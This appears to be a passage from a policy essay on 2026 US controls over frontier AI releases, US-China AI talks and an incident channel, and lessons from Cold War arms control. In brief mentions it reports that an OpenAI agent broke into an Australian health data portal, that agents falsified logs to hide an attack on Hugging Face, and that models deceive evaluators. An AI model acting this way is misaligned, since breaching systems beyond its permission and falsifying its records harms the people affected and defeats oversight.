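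The restrictions lasted 19 days. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and Anthropic restored both models to their usual customers on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let the authorities test its future frontier models before release. Anthropic also planned a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

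On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Google also gave the government early access to a model that Google released later in July.

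Officials say all this is voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official on the GPT-5.6 launch: "No such permission is required or granted." But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary system of approval.

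The critics have the better argument about how it works in practice. Just Security, a legal website, points out that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system by order without a statute allowing it. But export law already lets the government cut off foreign customers, and Anthropic's experience shows that this can leave Americans without the model too. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Any company that gets a similar request now knows that the government could use export law against it if it refuses.

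The US government finished its review framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Secrecy may help to hide weaknesses from attackers, but it also prevents other governments from copying the framework or recognising its results.

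### What happened abroad?

Foreign reactions to the June shutdown were mostly about access to American models. Asian technology executives promoted their own products as alternatives. European politicians renewed calls for independence from American technology, and Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a "kill-switch" and was willing to use it. The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026) reports that EU officials held talks with Washington about restoring access, and that Austria suggested hosting Anthropic in Europe. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the risk of depending on a few models to the 2008 financial crisis.

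On 16 July the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent American diplomats around the world a cable on how to answer these fears. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, he told them to say that short pauses and a 30-day testing window were not a kill switch, and that the government had no "magic button". He also told them to argue against "digital sovereignty", a term used in the cable for measures such as restricting American companies' market access, charging them network fees or making them follow local content rules. They were to promote American AI as the best available and describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of money. In February he had told diplomats to oppose foreign limits on how American companies handle data.

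Rubio was right that the government had no hidden switch inside the models, but it didn't need one, because Anthropic controls access to Fable and Mythos and turned them off the day it received the letter. The cable also promised foreign customers that American companies could build them independent AI infrastructure: "They build it. It's yours." A country could own the data centre and still lose access to a closed model that runs in it. Edward Fishman, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the message would be hard to sell because the Trump administration had often used tariffs and sanctions against its allies.

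The cable also shows that Washington was working against the Brussels effect while trying to limit the damage from its own restrictions. The Trump administration wants other countries to buy American models but not to regulate the companies that make them. But foreign governments have more reason to regulate or replace a supplier that could suddenly become unavailable.

The shutdown may have helped Chinese developers, because nobody can switch off their open-weight models in this way. The American framework exempts open models from review, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report. If so, the government can delay mainly the leading American companies' models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, similarly warned during the June restrictions that the United States was abandoning its strategy for winning the race "at our peril",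 according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). No published figures show how many customers switched, and a shutdown of less than three weeks may have affected customers' plans more than their purchases.

American secrecy could also reduce testing elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments for such testing. If it does, an American safety measure would leave those governments knowing less about the models their citizens use.

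### Have any of these rules slowed development?

So far, the rules have changed what companies publish and when customers get new models much more than how fast companies build them. The public delays of summer 2026 lasted 19 days for Anthropic's models and about two weeks for OpenAI's. Both companies could keep training and preparing their next models while they waited. A review of up to 30 days might not delay a release if the company does its own final tests during it.

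The government came closest to slowing research when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable and Mythos. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who rely on the newest models for their work. The Blaze also reports that the August framework limits employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review. That limit would matter more than the ban, because it would apply to every model under review. Judging by Gould and Bostock's simulations of similar waits, a 30-day wait for each new model would probably delay superintelligence by one to four months in total. But the report is second-hand, and Trump's order mentions only giving the government access, not limiting employees' access.

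State laws might slow a company that makes strong promises. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, including its rules on internal model use. If Anthropic wrote that it would stop training at a certain level of danger, the state could fine it for continuing. Anthropic could avoid the fine by changing its framework first, or by never making such a precise promise. The law may therefore encourage vague commitments, which is a drawback of making companies write their own rules.

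A rule on training would have much wider effects. If Congress required a pause between models, people in Europe and India would also wait longer for new American ones. The EU could try something similar by barring models that developers trained too hastily. It has a large market and experienced regulators, but American companies could respond by leaving Europe with older models. The reaction to the June shutdown suggests how unpopular that would be. Neither the US nor the EU could use such a rule to slow a Chinese developer that sold mainly at home.

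## What have governments agreed on AI, and why not more?

American rules cannot slow a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, so slowing AI in both countries would need the consent of China's government. The two governments resumed formal talks on AI in 2026, after a gap of about two years. They have agreed to keep talking and to set up a way of warning each other about AI incidents, but neither has accepted any limit on what its companies build.

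### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 часа's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. They held no second round before President Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment.

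Trump raised the subject again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft orders, farm exports and rare earths among the results but does not mention AI. A few days later, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Neither government announced a signed AI safety pact, though some websites have described one.

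In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for 12 hours to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent wanted an "incident line" and shared procedures for handling uncontrollable AI agents and non-state actors seeking cyber or biological weapons. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gives AI a regular place on the agenda of two very senior officials, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only until January.

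When Xi's visit ended on 25 September, the US and Chinese governments published almost identical commitments. They would hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in November and set up a channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House summary in The Korea Times. CBS News reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump announced that he and Xi would call AI "super intelligence". China replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint.

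The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent announced their understanding that a human should be involved in any major military operation. According to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That wording covers all AI but sets no limit on military systems.

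| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides agreed | Who has confirmed it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To open a dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry and Bessent | Holding talks |
| Washington, September | To hold the next exchange in November and set up an incident channel | Both governments, in writing | Holding another meeting and creating the channel, with no published deadline for the channel |
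| Shenzhen, November | To involve a human in major military operations | Bessent, in an interview | Nothing specific enough for the other side to check |

It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Bessent had expected the two teams to meet again in Shenzhen, and the presidents discussed AI there. But 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had scheduled the next round for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of such a meeting by 5 December.

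### How would the incident channel work?

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Such an intrusion is realistic, because Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal.

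Messages through the channel could help even if governments sometimes lied. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report 90% of accidents, and would falsely report 30% of attacks as accidents. A report should then lower the officials' estimated chance of an attack from 50% to 25%, while silence should raise it to nearly 88%. If Washington reported the same share of attacks as of accidents, a report would not change their estimate.

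Both governments would first have to find out about incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. California already requires such reports, but companies have up to 15 days to file them unless lives are in danger, and a cyberattack could be over by then. Even a prompt report from an honest company could be wrong. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs.

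Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. A definition limited to serious harm would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out early warnings, such as a model deceiving its evaluators without hurting anyone.

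The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also said in a speech on 10 November that he expects the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing models before release. 世界新聞網's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* points out that he did not promise any limits on development.

### Why won't Washington slow down while it is ahead?

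The US and Chinese governments both expect AI to have a large effect on economic and military power. Premier Li Qiang has called it a new engine of growth, and Trump thinks whoever wins the AI race will probably win outright. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the size of the US lead makes cooperation harder, because it is large enough that the United States wants to protect it but small enough that China believes it can catch up.

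In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is well ahead readily accepts a pause because it expects to win anyway. But after the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to its rival. Roussel and colleagues assume that the leading country takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, and Trump mostly doesn't. He also sees benefits in speed that their model leaves out.

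Trump told CBS that he was not against guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States in second place behind China. But VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the APEC summit. He therefore seems more likely to accept American testing rules than a treaty that sets limits. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times. In his public remarks, Xi was more cautious and stressed that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

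Trump's confidence may have made the talks possible. Chan thinks it lets the president approve discussions that a more worried leader might avoid, but he considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If the US waits until its lead disappears, it will have less to offer China in return for restraint.

### Why does China suspect a trap?

Chinese state media have treated American proposals for pacing AI as a way to contain China. The *Global Times* attacked Amodei's September plan as containment, partly because he wanted to keep export controls. Asia Times (2026) reports that other commentators thought Washington held the summit to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They also expected the US to tighten its controls further.

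This suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei and Bessent both want the United States to stay ahead, and an equal slowdown would favour the country in front. China might be more willing to agree if it gained access to chips or a guaranteed share of the benefits. The *Global Times* has its own reason to attack the plan, since China's rulers benefit when other countries blame Washington for the lack of cooperation.

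Officials in Beijing have been friendlier than the newspapers. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo calls the talks part of a constructive relationship with the United States, but says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China has more support at the UN, particularly from developing countries that want access to AI, than in one-on-one talks with the United States. The Trump administration rejects a large UN role, so the two governments disagree about both the venue and the agenda.

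Export controls make the suspicion worse. The US Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had suggested that the two sides discuss chips separately to improve the atmosphere for the AI talks. Separate discussions may make it easier to meet, but they leave the subject that matters most to China's developers out of the AI talks. Limits on their compute would affect how much they had to give up in any slowdown.

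The two countries do bargain over other controls. China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, after Trump raised tariffs in 2025, and American officials have been trying to restore supplies ever since. The trade board that the presidents created in May covers only "non-sensitive" goods. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the board "a management device" because it seems to leave out advanced chips, AI and military technology.

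### Which dangers worry each side?

American officials talk mostly about the misuse of AI by people outside either government, such as hackers and makers of biological weapons. Chinese officials share those worries but also stress unequal access. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025) reports Li's warning that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Sun expected the dialogue to include AI's effects on society, such as fewer jobs for young people.

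Non-state actors threaten both the US and China, so they are the easiest subject for talks to start with, but even here the two countries' interests conflict. China promotes open-weight models abroad, especially in developing countries. If the US asked China to keep dangerous models from criminals, China might have to restrict one of its most successful exports. China could answer that hackers also misuse models sold by American companies, though those companies can cut off customers who do this.

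The governments say less publicly about AI that escapes human control. Xi often mentions control, and a Chinese standards committee lists models that deceive evaluators as a danger. Bessent plans to discuss uncontrollable agents in the dialogue, despite Trump's optimism. Officials could work together on such failures without agreeing on how likely an extinction-level disaster is. A slowdown would probably require more agreement, because both countries would give up something valuable to reduce that risk.

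### How does military use make agreement harder?

The political scientist John Herz described the *security dilemma* in 1950. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, so all of them can end up less secure even if none wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

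AI fits the second condition closely. Anthropic gave power and water companies access to Mythos so that they could repair flaws in their systems. A Chinese general could see that the United States might use the same model to find flaws in China's systems. The repairs themselves could look threatening, because a country with well-protected infrastructure can attack others with less fear of retaliation in kind. American officials have the same difficulty with China's models, and inspecting a model's weights would not reveal whether its owner meant to attack or defend.

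AI might also fit the first condition, at least in hacking. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and persuade everyone to install the update, while an attacker may need only one machine that nobody updated. Attackers could lose this advantage if AI makes repairs much faster.

Because soldiers and civilians use the same models, an agreement to slow frontier AI would also be a form of arms control. If it exempted military work, either government could move its best developers into a military programme and continue there. If it covered military work, each government would have to accept limits on its armed forces and reveal enough for the other to verify them. Limits on a missile can sometimes leave the rest of the economy unaffected, but limits on a frontier model would also affect the companies that use it to write software or design drugs.

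Speed adds to the pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. If one side's commanders can act in minutes, the other side's have reason to stop waiting for careful human review. Liao supports clear limits because he fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

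The Shenzhen understanding doesn't settle how much review is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. An officer with an hour to approve 500 targets would have about seven seconds for each. That would count as human involvement but allow very little judgement. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

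The understanding could still be useful. It covers far more than the 2024 nuclear pledge, and it gives officers in both countries a principle to cite when someone proposes taking humans out of a decision. But the 2024 pledge appeared in both governments' accounts and concerned a single decision, so it is easier to tell what would violate that pledge.

Broader efforts to limit military AI have run into the same problem. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed principles for responsible military use of AI, but the United States and China did not. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

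### Could the talks grow into something larger?

Some observers see the dialogue as a foundation for further cooperation. In an analysis published after the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and said the meeting had moved AI into a more practical framework. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News that regular work between officials could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone. On this view, even talks on modest subjects are useful, because officials who agree on a definition of an incident or compare their test results will have something to build on if a serious accident makes their leaders more willing to act.

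Others think the two countries are already close to the limit of what they can agree on. McGuire said the modest results of the September summit might be about as much as the current relationship allows, though he thought the talks could help each government understand the risks. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded that the May summit had left strategic competition unchanged.

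The record so far supports the sceptics' doubts about limits and the optimists' hopes for continued contact. Three presidential meetings in seven months produced no restriction on development, but the talks survived new chip controls and the scandal over a suspected Chinese spy that led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia. The optimists would have better evidence if the governments set up a working channel with named officials and one of them then reported an embarrassing incident of its own, since reporting only a rival's failures would concede very little.

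A change of leader could undo even this progress. An American president can usually abandon an informal understanding without asking Congress, but a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. AI talks have already had one such restart. The dialogue that China's Commerce Ministry called the "first" took place more than two years after the Geneva meeting.

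China therefore has reason to discount American promises that extend beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Xi has no fixed term and could keep a promise for many years, but the United States worries that few institutions in China could stop him from breaking it. These doubts matter most for an agreement in which one side gives something up early and gets its reward later.

A new leader could also be more willing to agree. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If such views spread in her party, a later administration might be more open to limits than Trump is. China would still have to decide whether to wait for that administration, and the AI that both governments want to manage will be much more capable by then.

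### What have other countries agreed?

The broadest early agreement came from a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but accepted no limits on AI. The declaration is still useful evidence that the American and Chinese governments have both formally acknowledged the danger.

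Later summits moved away from that concern or lost the support of one of the main countries. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Summits have attracted the most support when they required little of governments, as in New Delhi in February 2026, where the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation.

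The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't limit AI capabilities, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, so it does little to address the race between the US and China. The UN has created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, but neither can make binding rules.

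China has been building an alternative. At an annual conference in July 2025, Li proposed an international body called the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials offered to host it in Shanghai. They presented the plan to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa and Germany. Beijing promises to share open-source technology and expertise with developing countries. At the July 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Supporters can argue that countries without frontier developers deserve a voice. The organisation may provide one while also being what the United States can see in it, a channel for Chinese technology and influence.

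Since December 2025 the United States has led Pax Silica, a group of countries trying to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. In November 2026 it signed an accord on AI supply with a small group of governments, nine according to a reporter's question quoted in 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed groups or divide AI along ideological lines. The accord may make its members less dependent on China, but it also gives Beijing another reason to think that Washington wants to contain China.

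### What leverage do smaller powers have?

Frontier developers depend on Taiwan for chips, on the Netherlands for the machines that print them, and on South Korean companies for most of the fast memory that sits beside them. Together, these suppliers could slow AI in both the United States and China. They are unlikely to try this against the United States, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support and the Dutch machines contain American parts that bring them under US export law. In practice, their leverage has mostly strengthened American pressure on China.

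The EU's large market gives it more power over what companies release in Europe than over what they develop elsewhere. Britain's influence comes partly from its AI Security Institute, whose findings can persuade governments that would not trust a rival's claims about a model.

Smaller countries also have an interest in incident reporting. The Australian data breach shows that an American model can cause trouble in a country outside the US-Chinese channel. If the US and China agreed to notify only each other, Australia could learn about the next breach only after its own systems were damaged. A wider reporting system would warn these countries earlier, but the US and China would share fewer secrets with a larger group.

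Britain is trying to give all these governments a common agenda. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in its announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

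The G20 has an important advantage over China's organisation and the American supply accord, because the United States and China are both members. It also includes the EU, Japan, South Korea and India, so a Compact could include both rivals and several of the countries that supply or regulate them. But G20 leaders decide by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block the text or accept only vague promises, and G20 declarations are not binding.

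Britain is also in an awkward position. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so he will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that Britain doesn't yet require of companies. A domestic law would make the request more convincing, but it could revive the fear of losing investment that delayed the earlier bill. Of the Compact's four subjects, incident disclosure probably has the best chance of agreement, since the US and China have already promised to set up a channel for it. Independent checks would be much harder to agree on, because both governments would have to let outsiders examine models they regard as sources of national power.

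## What do earlier agreements between rivals show?

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for most of the Cold War over whether to let outsiders inspect their weapons programmes. They could not agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, but they began limiting their missiles in 1972. Both also joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. They later joined a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country has obeyed it.

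### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed giving a new international authority control of the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

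Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, according to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs first, within three months, and that each punish violations under its own laws.

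Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one country was left exposed. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. It was, under a crash programme that Stalin had started in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

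In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but he wanted them under the Security Council, where he had a veto. A UN commission backed Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Many American officials expected the US to keep its nuclear monopoly for years, so they worried too little about an arms race. Two government science advisers had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in about five.

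A US-Chinese agreement on AI would face the same problem of who gives something up first. Under Amodei's plan, for example, the United States could ask China to reveal its data centres while still denying it the best chips. But neither country has a monopoly on AI, so both could make a concession at each step, which was hard to arrange when only one country had the atomic bomb.

### The missile treaties

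The two superpowers made more progress when they limited weapons they could count.

| Agreement | Main limits | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range land-based missiles: 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. Launchers on submarines: up to 710 and 950 | Satellites and other intelligence |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site; one site from 1974 | Satellites and other intelligence |
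| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; the two countries destroyed 2,692 | Inspections for 13 years, including constant monitoring of one factory on each side |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, under agreed counting rules | Satellites, exchanges of data and inspections |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each | Exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year |

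Governments sign arms control treaties to disarm, to make war less likely or to gain an advantage, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty combined these aims. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missiles than the United States, but the Soviet Union had been building them quickly while the United States had stopped adding to its total. The United States was also ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. In return for accepting limits on its missiles, the Soviet Union got limits on American missile defences and recognition as an equal. SALT I counted launchers instead of warheads, so both countries could keep adding warheads. An AI agreement that counted only chips would have a similar gap, since developers could keep finding ways to do more with each chip.

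The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached an agreement later. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s, military missiles and civilian space rockets used similar launch pads, and only inspectors could have told them apart. By the 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, which looked nothing like civilian launch pads.

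The INF Treaty covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night without satellites seeing them. American negotiators first demanded inspections of any site at any time, but then realised they could not let Soviet inspectors do the same in the United States. They settled for monitoring one missile factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones made there.

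The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, although the end of the Cold War accounts for much of the decline. Most of the arms control treaties have since collapsed. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

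Sceptics think inspections are of limited use if governments ignore what they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it stayed in the treaty for another five years.

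### Why is arms control so rare?

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should both gain from limits backed by inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how the base is defended. A deal needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain by using what it learned to attack. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

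Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Leaving out a discount for delay, a country has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the two countries save by keeping the deal, and so the most one could offer the other for complying. G is how much better off a successful cheater would be than one that was caught, and k is the cost of trying.

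If S is 20, G is 100, k is 2 and a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, monitoring must catch at least a third of attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, monitoring must catch 87.5%. If inspections that catch more than half of attempts would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, the countries could reach a deal in the slower case (10%) but not in the faster one (20%).

AI would make the condition harder to meet. Progress is fast, which raises λ, and a country that expects a decisive advantage puts a high value on G. The model also counts arming only as a cost, whereas AI research can pay for itself. If secret research added 2 points to the cheater's payoff instead of subtracting 2, monitoring in the slower case would have to catch 56% of attempts instead of a third. But the risk of a shared catastrophe would raise S, because both countries would gain more from keeping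 the deal.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

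Britain faced a milder version of the problem between the world wars. It accepted limits on battleships, which spies could easily count, but opposed inspections of its land and air forces. Naval leaders feared that inspectors would see how low the navy's stocks of war material had fallen. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases are strong evidence that exposure matters, though the Baruch Plan also failed for the simpler reason that many American officials did not want to give up their nuclear monopoly.

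### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as vaccines, and it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing, and it hoped other countries would stop too.

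The Soviet Union benefited from American restraint while expanding its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug producer. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and the West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

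Later attempts to add inspections to the ban faced Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. In 2001 the United States rejected draft inspection rules, arguing that inspectors would miss violations but might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The ban still discourages countries from openly building biological weapons. But countries could secretly break a pledge to slow AI in the same way if it had no inspections, because a secret training programme could look like an ordinary business.

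### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Factories used these chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty's members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to stop almost entirely. They have now phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. Everyone gained protection from skin cancer, and the treaty's terms gave countries further reasons to join.

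Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes and could expect to sell more of them under a ban. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined only after the fund was created. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country.

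Governments report how much CFC they produce, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air, so they can detect cheating without inspecting factories. In 2018 they found that levels of one banned CFC were falling too slowly. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions dropped after the Chinese authorities acted.

AI has no equivalent of the substitutes that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. A slower or safer model might not give a company everything that a faster programme would. But the protocol's trade measures suggest a way to use export controls. A country could escape the protocol's trade ban by joining, whereas the United States has not offered to lift its chip controls if China slows down. The United States could release chips in stages as China accepted limits and inspections. That would give China a reason to join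 an agreement, although it would keep the chips if it later left.

### Which case does AI resemble?

No earlier case matches AI on every point.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Strategic missiles | Biological weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
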